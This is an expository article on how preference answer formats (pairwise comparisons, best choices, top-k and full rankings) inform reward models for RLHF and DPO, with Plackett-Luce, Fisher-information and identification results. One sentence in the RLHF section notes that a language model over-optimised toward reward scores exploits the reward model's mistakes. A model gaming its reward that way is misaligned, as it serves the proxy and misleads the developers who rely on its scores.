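# Full Rankings versus Top Choices in Learning Human Values

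## The answer formats and the models used to read them

A preference ranking orders options from the one a person likes most to the one they like least. Economists have used rankings to forecast demand for electric cars, sociologists have used them to find out what employers look for in graduates, and voters in some elections rank candidates on the ballot. Developers of language models now collect the same kind of data. They show people several machine-written responses to a request, ask which are better, and train the model to produce responses like the ones people prefer.

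An asker can have people name a favourite, rank their top few options, or rank every option. Longer answers take more effort, and it is not obvious that the extra effort is worthwhile. The lower part of a ranking might show something about a person's values that their favourite doesn't, but it might also be guesswork, or a tactical move by someone who knows how the asker will count the answers.

### One prompt, four responses

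Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord who refuses to return it. Response A explains the tenant's rights and drafts a letter. Response B explains the rights but doesn't draft a letter. Response C only advises the tenant to see a lawyer, and response D suggests threatening the landlord. An annotator (a person who judges responses for a developer) privately ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst.

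The menu is the set of options shown in one question. In a pairwise comparison, the menu holds two responses and the annotator names the better one. In a best choice, or top choice, the annotator names only the most preferred option on a menu of any size. In a top-k ranking, the annotator orders the k most preferred options and leaves the rest unordered. In a best-worst choice, the annotator names the most and the least preferred options, and in a full ranking, the annotator orders them all. Four responses make six pairs, and one can count how many of them each answer settles.

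| Format | What the annotator reports | Pairs settled, of six | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison of A and B | A | 1 | 2 |
| Best choice | A | 3 | 4 |
| Top-2 ranking | A, then B | 5 | 12 |
| Best-worst choice | A best, D worst | 5 | 12 |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | 6 | 24 |

The top-2 ranking and the best-worst choice give the developer the annotator's preference on the same number of pairs, but each omits a different pair. After a top-2 ranking, the developer does not know whether the annotator prefers the unhelpful C to the harmful D, and after a best-worst choice, whether the annotator prefers B to C. Counting pairs is a crude way to measure the information in an answer, because the pairs within it are not separate pieces of evidence. If A beats B and B beats C, the annotator's ordering already implies that A beats C.

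Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, treat most of these formats as ordered lists of the k best items from a menu. Setting k to one gives a best choice, and setting it to the size of the menu gives a full ranking. Best-worst choice does not fit this scheme, and some standard software cannot read it. According to its manual, the *cmrologit* command in the statistics package Stata can analyse rankings that stop early, but not data in which people name the best and worst of four cars and leave the middle two unordered.

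### Utility with a random part

People do not answer with perfect consistency, and two people seldom agree on everything, so a model of their answers needs an element of chance. A random utility model supplies it by giving each option i a utility made of two parts:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + εᵢ

The analyst wants to learn the fixed part uᵢ. The random part εᵢ varies from one answer to the next. The person chooses the option with the highest total Uᵢ as best, and ranks the options from highest total to lowest.

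Analysts disagree about what the random part stands for. In Stata's manual, it captures every attribute of an option that the analyst left out. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the idiosyncratic tastes of a person drawn at random from a population. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) uses it more broadly for the analyst's uncertainty about utilities, whatever the source. A lapse of attention would enter the equation in the same way. This ambiguity is harmless when predicting the next answer, but it matters a good deal when saying what people value, because a real difference between two people and a slip by one of them end up in the same term.

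To get probabilities the analyst must pick a distribution for the random part. The usual pick is the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer tail on the right, drawn independently for each option. It has little psychological motivation (the Stata manual admits to "computational convenience") but it gives a very simple formula. Write vᵢ for the exponential of uᵢ and call it the option's strength. The probability that a person picks option i as best from a menu is then

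P(i is best) = vᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all options on the menu)

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of best choices. The person picks the best option from the whole menu, removes it, picks the best of what remains, and goes on until one option is left. For a ranking that puts option 1 first, option 2 second and so on down to option n, the probability is

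P(1, 2, …, n) = v₁/(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) × v₂/(v₂ + … + vₙ) × … × vₙ₋₁/(vₙ₋₁ + vₙ)

The Plackett-Luce model is named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published the underlying axiom in 1959, and R. L. Plackett, who derived the same model in 1975. Economists call it the rank-ordered logit, and marketing researchers call it the exploded logit.

If three options A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7. Once A is removed, B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.38, so people would give it less than half the time even though it is the most likely ranking. The order B, A, C comes next at 0.23, and the complete reversal C, B, A has probability 0.05.

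The other formats follow from the same formula. For a menu of two, the formula has only one factor, and A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for pairwise comparisons. The probability of a top-k ranking is the product of the first k factors. If a fourth option D also has strength 1, the top-2 ranking "A, then B" has probability 4/8 × 2/4 = 1/4, with no factor for choosing between C and D because the ranking doesn't order them. The probability of a best-worst choice is the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings that fit it. "A best, D worst" fits the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D, whose probabilities add up to about 0.21.

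Splitting a ranking into choices also makes it easy to analyse. *Survey Statistics* (2026) describes a ranking of three options as two "pseudo-observations", one choice from three and one from two, so a program written for best choices can also handle rankings. In all of these cases only relative strength counts, since doubling every strength leaves every probability unchanged. The answers can therefore show how far A is above B, but not whether the person likes either of them.

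### What the product takes for granted

The formula uses the same strengths at every step, regardless of which options have already been removed. This is valid only under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. With the strengths above, the odds of A against B are two to one whether or not C is available. According to *Preselection Bandits* (2019), Plackett-Luce is the only model that satisfies Luce's axiom, which includes this assumption.

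A race shows why the steps fit together. Each option gets a random finishing time, exponentially distributed with its strength as the rate, so an option of strength 4 takes on average a quarter as long as an option of strength 1. The negative logarithms of these times are exactly the utilities with Gumbel noise, and the order of finishing is the ranking. Exponential times are memoryless, so once A has finished, the time B and C have already spent running doesn't affect which of them finishes next. If B is twice as strong as C, it beats C with probability 2/3, just as it would if A had never entered.

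*Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) distinguishes two ways of getting a ranking from a random utility model. One draws a utility for every option once and sorts the options by those utilities. The other repeatedly chooses the best remaining option, with a fresh draw each time. With Gumbel noise, the two procedures give the same probabilities, so the probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of ordinary best choices. With other random utility models, the procedures generally give different probabilities, and the probability of a ranking obtained by sorting no longer factorises in this way.

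Human preferences often violate IIA. Xu and colleagues imagine a population split evenly between dog lovers and cat lovers, who must choose among the words "dog", "cat" and "feline". Cat lovers do not care whether they pick "cat" or "feline". When the options are "dog" and "cat", each word gets half the choices. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with its half and give the synonyms a quarter each, but under IIA the odds of "dog" against "cat" must stay even, so "dog" drops to a third. Rankings have a similar problem. In this population, a quarter of people would rank "cat" first, "feline" second and "dog" last. Multiplying the true best-choice probabilities gives 1/4 × 1/2, or an eighth, because the second factor ignores that a person who has just picked "cat" must be a cat lover.

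Xu and colleagues then showed that the problem can reverse a trained model's rankings. They collected short responses from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4 to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators favoured a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time. A scoring model trained on best choices from pairs ranked the two kinds correctly in about 70 per cent of test cases. When each training menu held one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50 per cent. The three GPT-4 responses were similar and split their 70 per cent of the choices, so each was chosen about 23 per cent of the time, less often than the GPT-3.5 response at about 30 per cent.

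The experiment used a single prompt, no human annotators and a deliberately lopsided menu, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. It also did not compare answer formats, though the format would affect the result. Suppose the same annotators had ranked all four responses, with 70 per cent putting the short one last and 30 per cent putting it first. The Plackett-Luce model would then give the short response about a quarter of the strength of each longer one. Fitting the model to best choices alone gives the short response nearly 1.3 times the strength of each longer one. The model is wrong in both cases, but here the lower ranks happen to correct the more important error, which is rating the short response above the others.

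The model also treats the top and bottom of a ranking differently. Because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, analyzing a ranking from worst to best can change the size of the estimates as well as their signs. In an example from Stata's manual, human resource managers ranked fictitious job applicants, and good grades had a weight of 1.98 when the analysis started from the best applicant and −1.21 when it started from the worst. The example is tiny, and according to the manual the difference should usually be unimportant. It is still relevant to learning from the options people dislike, because the standard model treats those options as what remained after the better ones were chosen.

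Ragain and Ugander relaxed IIA by keeping the step-by-step construction but replacing the fixed strengths with choice models in which the menu can change the odds. On sushi preferences, ranked-choice elections, car races and search results, these models predicted unseen rankings better than Plackett-Luce. They predicted first place about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and were better at predicting the later places. Someone who looks only at top choices can therefore miss a failure of IIA.

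The main alternative, the Mallows model, does not assign strengths to the options. It starts from a central ranking and makes every other ranking less likely the further away it lies, usually measured by the number of pairs on which the two disagree. A ranking at distance d has probability proportional to φᵈ, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 and a smaller φ means closer agreement. With A, B, C at the centre and φ = 0.5, the central ranking has probability 0.38, as in the example above. But swapping the top two options gives a ranking with probability 0.19, the same as swapping the bottom two, while Plackett-Luce gave 0.23 for the top swap and 0.19 for the bottom one. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) points out that both models are limited because they centre on a single ordering. A population with two opposed camps needs a richer model, such as a mixture model, which gives each group its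 own preferences.

### From answers to a trained language model

Developers use these formulas to build a reward model, a model that gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. The score plays the part of the utility u, and training adjusts the reward model until the annotators' recorded answers are as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. For one comparison, the quantity to minimise is

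loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of 2/3. For full rankings, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the Plackett-Luce product in the same way. Developers can also break a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT model.

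Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores to train the language model. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen copy from before this stage. This is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained too strongly towards high scores will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

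Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. For any given scores, the language model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known formula, and one can run that formula backwards. The implied score of a response is then

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the frozen copy)

plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Bradley-Terry depends only on differences between scores, so the common term cancels, and the developer can put the implied scores straight into the loss above. Training runs on a fixed set of comparisons, and the model need not write new responses along the way. Lambert notes that a version for full rankings exists but that practitioners use it far less.

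DPO still relies on the assumptions about how people answer. Xu and colleagues proved that, in a simplified population of two groups, DPO and RLHF with a reward model can fail in the same way when people pick the best of three or more options.

### Four things to ask of a format

If everyone shares one scale of strengths and differs only by chance, each further rank is another observation of that scale and should make the estimates more precise. In Stata's data on eight sets of ten applicants, the standard error on the weight of good grades was 0.45 with rankings of the best six and 1.11 with only the top choice from each set. How large this gain is in general, and whether many short answers could match a few long ones, are questions for statistical theory.

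People may not share one scale. A developer might then want to know whether the annotators who favour the tenant's letter also put the threat last, or whether some of them would rank it second. That depends on how preferences go together within each person, which more precise averages do not show. A format can therefore be excellent for estimating a shared scale but reveal little about groups whose preferences differ.

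Both kinds of gain depend on people filling in the lower ranks as carefully as the first. Plackett-Luce assumes they do, because its random part has the same spread at every step, but some researchers suspect that later choices are more random. If they are right, an analyst who treats every rank as equally reliable may get worse estimates than one who uses only the top choices.

People may misreport their preferences deliberately as well as carelessly. An annotator or voter who knows how the answers will affect the outcome may rank a strong rival to their favourite last, even though they think it second best. They can do this consistently, so a check for random error would not catch it. A full ranking gives them more places to misreport, but they can also misreport a top choice by naming an option with a chance of winning instead of a hopeless favourite.

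## Theorems on how much each format reveals about a shared scale

Suppose for now that everyone shares one scale of strengths, and that the Plackett-Luce model correctly describes the randomness in their answers. We can then calculate how much more a longer answer reveals about that scale.

### Counting in bits

A person's answer carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where N is the number of different answers they could give. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. For a menu of four, the limit is 2 bits for a best choice, 3.58 for a top-2 ranking and 4.58 for a full ranking. For a menu of nine, the limits are 3.17, 6.17 and 18.47.

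These are maximums, because a more predictable answer carries less information. If A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, a choice of the best option carries 1.75 bits on average, and a full ranking carries about 4.08.

The developer wants to know the strengths, though, and bits are a poor measure of how much an answer reveals about them. The number of bits is highest when all strengths are equal, because every ranking is then equally likely, but in that case the order of any one ranking is pure chance. Many of the bits in a long ranking may therefore be only noise. A better measure is how much the answers depend on the strengths.

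### Fisher information

Statisticians measure this dependence with Fisher information. In a model where the probability of each answer depends on an unknown number u, each answer has a slope, which is the rate at which its log probability rises as u increases. The slope is positive for answers that favour a higher u and negative for answers that favour a lower one, and it averages to zero at the true u. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Information from independent answers adds up, and no unbiased estimate of u can have a variance below 1 divided by the total (the Cramér-Rao bound). With enough data, maximum likelihood gets arbitrarily close to this bound.

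For a best choice from r options, the log probability of picking option i is

log P(i is best) = uᵢ − log(exp u₁ + … + exp uᵣ)

Let pⱼ be the probability that the person picks option j. The slope with respect to uⱼ is 1 − pⱼ if they pick j and −pⱼ otherwise, so its variance is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The variances over all r options sum to 1 − (p₁² + … + pᵣ²). When all strengths are equal, every pⱼ is 1/r and the sum is 1 − 1/r.

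A full ranking of K options is a best choice from K, then from K − 1, and so on down to two. The slopes at different steps are uncorrelated, so their information adds up:

(1 − 1/K) + (1 − 1/(K−1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K

Here H_K is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derived the same quantity in matrix form.

For a menu of four, a full ranking contributes 1.92 and a best choice 0.75, so one ranking gives as much information as 2.56 best choices. For a menu of nine, they contribute 6.17 and 0.89, a ratio of 6.9. Because options with equal strengths are interchangeable, the same ratios apply to information about the difference in utility between any two of them. For a menu of four, the standard error of this difference is about 0.28 with 100 best choices and about 0.18 with 100 full rankings. It would take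 256 best choices to match the precision of those rankings.

The table gives the figures for equal strengths. Menus of different sizes are comparable if the developer draws them at random from a larger pool.

| Answer | Maximum bits | Fisher information | Information per option shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Best of 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Top 2 of 4 | 3.58 | 1.42 | 0.35 |
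| Best and worst of 4 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| Full ranking of 4 | 4.58 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| Best of 9 | 3.17 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Top 2 of 9 | 6.17 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Best and worst of 9 | 6.17 | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| Full ranking of 9 | 18.47 | 6.17 | 0.69 |

Each later step of a ranking adds less information because it is a choice among fewer options. With four options, the steps add 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50, so even the last choice, between the two worst options, adds two thirds as much as the first. The table also shows how much the pairs within a ranking overlap as evidence. A full ranking of four options orders six pairs but is worth only 3.8 independent comparisons, and a full ranking of nine orders 36 pairs but is worth only 12.3.

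The last column is the most relevant if annotators spend most of their time reading the responses. By that measure, full rankings get better as the menu grows, while best choices get worse because people read more options and still report only one. For very long rankings, the figure approaches 1, which is what an analyst would gain from seeing each noisy utility directly.

Hajek and colleagues checked this in simulations. They generated full rankings of 1,024 items and cut each one into shorter rankings of k items, so that the number of items shown stayed the same. Cutting the rankings into pairs made the squared error about four times as large when all strengths were equal, as expected from the last column (0.25 for pairs against nearly 1 for full rankings), and about six times as large when the strengths differed so much that the strongest item would beat the weakest 98 per cent of the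 time.

### Why the worst option counts for so much

In the table, best-worst choice does better than a top-2 ranking, although the two formats allow the same number of answers. Naming only the worst of four options would contribute 1.56, more than twice as much as naming only the best. Naming the worst gives information about all three steps because that option lost at each one, whereas naming the best gives information only about the first.

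This result strongly favors asking people what they dislike only because of the assumed shape of the noise. The Gumbel distribution has a long right tail, so a lucky draw can easily lift a weak option into first place, while an unlucky draw seldom drops a strong option into last. If the long tail were on the left, the figures for best and worst would swap, and if the noise were symmetric, they would be equal. Researchers chose the Gumbel distribution for convenience, not because people's dislikes are steadier than their likes, so the advantage of naming the worst option is only as credible as that assumption.

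### Unequal strengths

When strengths differ, a step contributes 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so more predictable choices contribute less. Moderate differences have little effect. With strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, the three steps contribute 0.66, 0.58 and 0.45, making the full ranking as informative as 2.57 best choices.

When one option dominates, the lower ranks can hold nearly all the information. With strengths 97, 1, 1 and 1, nearly everyone names A, so the best choice contributes only 0.06, while the next two steps contribute about 0.65 and 0.50. A full ranking then carries as much information as about 20 best choices. Almost all of the gain concerns B, C and D, however, because A is usually chosen first and the later steps then don't help place it on the scale. A developer would need the lower ranks to learn which of the bad responses is worst, but would gain almost nothing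 from them in finding the best one.

Simulations in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) come close to the equal-strength figures. In one, simulated judges ranked menus of five drawn from 1,000 objects whose utilities lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The standard deviation of an estimated utility was 0.234 with best choices, 0.166 with top-2 rankings and 0.124 with full rankings. Since information is the inverse of variance, a full ranking was worth about 3.6 best choices, compared with 3.4 from the formula for equal strengths.

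In a related experiment with fewer menus, the best-choice data had no maximum-likelihood estimate in 3 of 300 runs, while the data from longer answers always had one. An estimate can fail to exist, for example, when an object never comes first, because the data then put no lower limit on its strength.

### Larger menus with and without longer answers

If people name only a winner, one might still expect a menu of twenty to be more useful than a menu of two. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved that in the worst case it is hardly any better. In their setting, an algorithm repeatedly picks a menu of k options from a pool of n, using earlier answers to decide what to ask next. It must find a nearly best option, meaning one that would beat the true best with probability above 1/2 − ε, and it may fail with probability at most δ. With winner-only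 answers, the number of menus that any algorithm needs is at least of order

(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

The bound does not depend on the menu size k. If each answer orders the top m options instead, the bound falls by a factor of m, to (n/(mε²)) × ln(1/δ). In both cases they gave algorithms that reach the bound up to logarithmic factors. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, likewise found that when the goal is to rank the whole pool, larger menus alone give no gain and top-m answers give an m-fold gain.

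Their explanation is that a larger menu tests more options at once but also has more options competing for first place, and the two effects cancel. The Fisher calculation leads to the same conclusion. A best choice contributes 0.5 on a menu of two and at most 1 on a menu of any size, so enlarging the menu can at most double the information, a constant factor which bounds of this kind don't capture. A top-m answer adds up m steps, each contributing between 0.5 and 1, so its information grows roughly in proportion to m.

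The match is close because these bounds describe the hardest pools, in which the options are nearly equal. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) covers easier pools. If strengths are scaled so that the best option has strength 1, the number of menus of k options its algorithm needs is proportional to the sum of the k largest strengths divided by k, and also depends on how far each option is from the best. For menus of ten, this factor is 0.99 if every rival has strength 0.99, and 0.11 if every rival has strength 0.01. When there is a clear favourite, larger menus can reduce the number needed by up to a factor of k even if people name only the winner, because each win counts against every rival on the menu.

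This is consistent with the example of the dominant option, where a best choice contributed almost no information, because finding the strongest option is easier than measuring its strength. If an option wins a hundred times in a row, it is very likely the best, but it is still very unclear whether it is 50 or 500 times as strong as the others. Top-m answers kept their m-fold advantage in this setting too.

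### Splitting rankings into pairs

Rank breaking splits rankings into pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model as if every pair came from a separate question. Although that assumption is false, the estimates from full rankings are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true strengths as the data grow. This is because under Plackett-Luce the probability that A ranks above B doesn't depend on the other options, so the pairs have the right frequencies. Han and Xu showed that the method amounts to finding the strengths at which each option's expected average rank equals its observed average rank.

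But an analyst who keeps only some of the pairs can get the wrong answer. Suppose A, B and C again have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and the analyst keeps only the pair formed by first and second place. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C have probabilities 8/21 and 8/35, so in the remaining pairs A beats B at odds of 5 to 3, although the true odds are 2 to 1. The odds are too low because the analyst has thrown out the rankings in which C came between A and B, and A beat B in most of those. With unlimited data, the estimated strengths would be in the proportions 10, 6 and 5 instead of the correct 20, 10 and 5.

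Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia worked out exactly which ways of splitting are consistent. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, restate their condition that an analyst who pairs the option in some position with any option below it must pair it with every option below it. Khetan and Oh's estimator also gives all the pairs for one position the same weight. Different positions can have different weights without harming consistency, but the choice of weights affects the accuracy of the estimates.

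Best choices, top-k rankings and full rankings all meet the condition if the analyst keeps every pair that the answer orders, but best-worst choices do not. If A is best and D is worst, the answer places B above D but leaves B and C unordered, so the analyst cannot pair B with everything below it. To meet the condition, the analyst must drop the pairs B–D and C–D and keep only the three that involve A. This in effect discards the worst choice, and with it more than half of the information in the table. To keep the worst choice, the analyst must use the full probability of the answer, which is a sum over two rankings for a menu of four but over 5,040 for a menu of nine.

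Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of learning from full rankings: splitting them into pairs and applying the Plackett-Luce formula. Their setting was modelled on RLHF, with each response's score a weighted sum of known features. They proved that both methods converge to the true weights, and that with enough data the Plackett-Luce estimates have lower variance.

Splitting rankings into pairs usually loses little information. With equal strengths, Han and Xu's variance formula implies that splitting keeps 94 per cent of the information in a ranking of four and 87.5 per cent in a ranking of nine. In their simulations with menus of five, the standard deviation was 0.130 with splitting and 0.124 without. Calculating these standard deviations took about 7 seconds for the split data and 143 seconds for the full formula, which averages over every possible order of each menu. Han and Xu considered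 the full calculation impractical for Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 runners, so they used pairs.

Splitting rankings into pairs can also make the error bars too small. Software that treats the six pairs from a ranking of four as independent calculates an information of 3.0, when the estimate really has 1.8. Its standard errors are then about 23 per cent too small, and for rankings of nine they are about 45 per cent too small. Keeping only pairs that share no option, such as A–B and C–D, avoids this because those pairs are independent under the model. Hajek and colleagues proved that this method is also optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but for a ranking of four it discards almost half of the information.

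### A guarantee that improves with the menu

Puzzlingly, the guarantees in RLHF theory used to get worse as rankings got longer. Zhu and colleagues proved an error bound for the Plackett-Luce formula that grows with the square of the menu size K, and two later bounds by other researchers grow with its cube. These bounds only limit how large the error can be, so they don't show that a developer should prefer pairs to longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues themselves suspected that their bound was loose.

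Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a guarantee that improves with the menu. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, their algorithm M-AUPO picks up to K responses, and a judge ranks them all. The algorithm starts with the pair whose ranking it expects to be most informative, and adds further responses as long as they do not lower the average uncertainty of the menu. After the last round, it uses the estimated scores to pick a response to any prompt. The error is the average shortfall in true score compared with the best available response. If every menu has K responses and each response has d features, the main term of the bound is of order

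d / √(T × K)

up to logarithmic factors. Going from pairs to menus of eight would halve it. This is also what the Fisher calculation suggests, since the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K and the error shrinks with the square root of the information.

The bound also has a term that matters when T is small, and for the full Plackett-Luce formula this term grows with the fourth power of K, so longer rankings are guaranteed to help only when there is enough data. Lee and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than order d/(K√T), which leaves open whether the error could fall in proportion to 1/K.

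Their experiments agree with the theorem. The error fell as K rose from 2 to 10 on synthetic data, and from 2 to 7 on two collections of real questions and answers. M-AUPO did better than picking menus at random. An existing reward model supplied the rankings for the real collections, so the experiments did not test whether people can rank seven answers as reliably as two. In the synthetic tests, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than the full formula, despite the proof that the full formula has lower variance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to approximations the full formula needs to pick a menu.

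### What the theorems assume

All of these results depend on having the right formula for the noise. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proved that pairwise comparisons may not determine the best policy (the best rule for what the system should do) if two formulas are possible and nobody knows which is correct. It also proved that the same can happen if there is no noise, so the better outcome always wins.

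The second result is surprising, but in these models the analyst infers the size of a preference from noise, meaning how often answers go the other way. Suppose one chatbot always gives response B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. Knowing that people prefer A to B and B to C does not settle which chatbot is better. The second is better if the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and worse if it is smaller. If the noise grows further down a ranking, the lower steps contribute less information than the formula says, and an analyst who ignores this will misjudge the gaps.

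Saha and Gopalan count each answer as one query regardless of its length, and Lee and colleagues do the same with rounds, but longer answers take people more time. Based on the Fisher figures, a full ranking of four is worth collecting if it takes less time than 2.56 best choices from the same menu, or 3.8 pairwise comparisons. For a menu of nine, the limits are 6.9 and 12.3. Zhu and colleagues restricted their analysis to small menus because people find it hard to compare many options at once, and they cite advice to ask about no more than seven.

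The theorems also assume that all annotators share a single scale. Suppose half of the annotators rank the four responses to the tenant in the order A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. If a developer splits these rankings into pairs, every comparison is tied, and the estimated strengths are all equal. Collecting more rankings would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong about every annotator.

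## Proofs of what top choices hide about a divided population

If half the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them in reverse, their best choices reveal the split. When all four responses are offered, A and D each get half the choices and B and C get none, even though every pairwise comparison is a tie. In 1998, however, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published an example of two different divided populations that cannot be distinguished by their best choices, even with unlimited answers on every possible menu and annotators who never make mistakes.

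### Two populations and eleven menus

In population 1, half the people rank the options A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In population 2, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. The four options can form eleven menus of two or more, and the table shows what each half picks from each menu.

| Menus | Population 1: A, B, C, D | Population 1: B, A, D, C | Population 2: A, B, D, C | Population 2: B, A, C, D |
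|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, ABC, ABD, ABCD | A | B | A | B |
| AC, AD, ACD | A | A | A | A |
| BC, BD, BCD | B | B | B | B |
| CD | C | D | D | C |

On ten of the menus, the A-first halves of the two populations pick the same option, and so do the B-first halves. On the menu of C and D, the halves swap choices from one population to the other, but each option still gets half the choices in both populations. Someone who sees only how often people pick each option from each menu therefore gets identical data from both.

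The two populations have no full ranking in common, so one person's full ranking is enough to tell which population they come from. Top-2 rankings of the full menu can't distinguish the populations, because in both, half are "A, then B" and half are "B, then A". Full rankings of any three of the four options can't either, because they occur in the same proportions in both populations.

Best-worst choices do separate the two populations, because people who name A as best name D as worst in population 1 and C in population 2. But they fail to separate some other populations. Of the 24 possible rankings, 12 can be reached from the ranking A, B, C, D by an even number of swaps between neighbours and 12 by an odd number. A population spread evenly over the first 12 gives the same best-worst answers on every menu as one spread evenly over the other 12.

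### Which opinions go together

Everyone in Fishburn's example prefers A and B to C and D, but they disagree about whether A is better than B and whether C is better than D. The choices show how many people are on each side of each disagreement, but not whether the people who favour A are the ones who favour C. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) describes this as knowing the row and column totals of a table without knowing its cells.

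The totals sometimes narrow the range of possible values for the cells. If 90 per cent of people prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer C to D, between 70 and 80 per cent must hold both preferences. With two even splits, as in Fishburn's example, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent.

Suppose people rank four values they want an AI assistant to respect: honesty, kindness, tradition and wealth. In population 1, people who put honesty first rank tradition above wealth, and people who put kindness first rank wealth above tradition. In population 2, this pattern is reversed. The developer has to set two policies, one for when honesty conflicts with kindness (a user asks whether their bad novel is good) and one for when tradition conflicts with wealth (a user wonders whether to sell the family farm). If the developer sides with honesty and tradition, half of population 1 gets its way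 on both policies and the other half on neither, while everyone in population 2 gets their way on exactly one. The developer cannot tell from people's best choices which of these outcomes it has produced.

Top choices also cannot guide a developer that wants to build one assistant for each camp. The developer would know that half its users want honesty first, but not what to tell those users about the farm.

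For some purposes the missing information makes no difference. Best choices from every menu determine how many people rank each option first, second and so on, as explained below. Any voting rule that adds up points for ranks, such as plurality or the Borda count, therefore gives the same result in both populations. But this requires data from all the menus, 11 for four options and 502 for nine. A developer who collects best choices only from the full menu would not even learn that people prefer A to C.

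### Why the problem starts at four options

With three options, people's top choices from every menu determine what share of them holds each ranking. Of the people who pick B from the menu of B and C, those who switch to A when it is added are exactly those who rank the options A, B, C. If 60 per cent pick B from the pair and 35 per cent pick it from all three, then 25 per cent hold that ranking. The same subtraction gives the share for each of the other five rankings.

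With four options, similar subtractions still give the share of people who rank an option directly below a particular set of others. The share who rank C third, with A and B above it, is

P(C from CD) − P(C from ACD) − P(C from BCD) + P(C from ABCD)

This is 1/2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1/2 in both of Fishburn's populations. Adding up such shares gives the number of people who put C third, but not the order in which they rank A and B above it. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that best choices contain no information beyond these shares, so two populations with the same shares make the same choices on every menu.

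*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) represents each ranking as a route from the full menu to the empty one that removes options one at a time, from best to worst. In Fishburn's example, half the people reach the menu of C and D by removing A and then B, and half by removing B and then A. Half then remove C next, and half remove D. Best choices determine the share of people who take each step, but not whether those who removed A first go on to remove C or D. Turansick proved that best choices determine a unique distribution of rankings if and only if no two of the routes that the data allow merge and then separate again.

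Block and Marschak's result for three options does not extend further because two routes can merge and separate once there are four. Barberà and Pattanaik showed in 1986 that identification generally fails with four or more options, and Fishburn's example showed that two indistinguishable populations can have no rankings in common. The failure is also common, since another distribution produces the same choices whenever at least a few people hold each possible ranking of four or more options.

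With four options, the top-choice shares from all eleven menus fall six numbers short of describing how a population divides among the 24 possible rankings. The shares on a menu of m options add up to one, so each menu gives m − 1 independent numbers. The eleven menus together give 17, but the description takes 23. With three options, the menus give five numbers, which is all the description takes.

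An analyst can make up the difference by assuming that nobody holds certain rankings. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, proved that for n options, best choices can identify the distribution only if the analyst allows at most

(n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2

rankings. That is 18 of 24 for four options, 50 of 120 for five, and 1,794 of 362,880 for nine, so with nine options the analyst must rule out more than 99.5 per cent of rankings in advance. Staying below the limit is not sufficient either, since Fishburn's example uses only four rankings.

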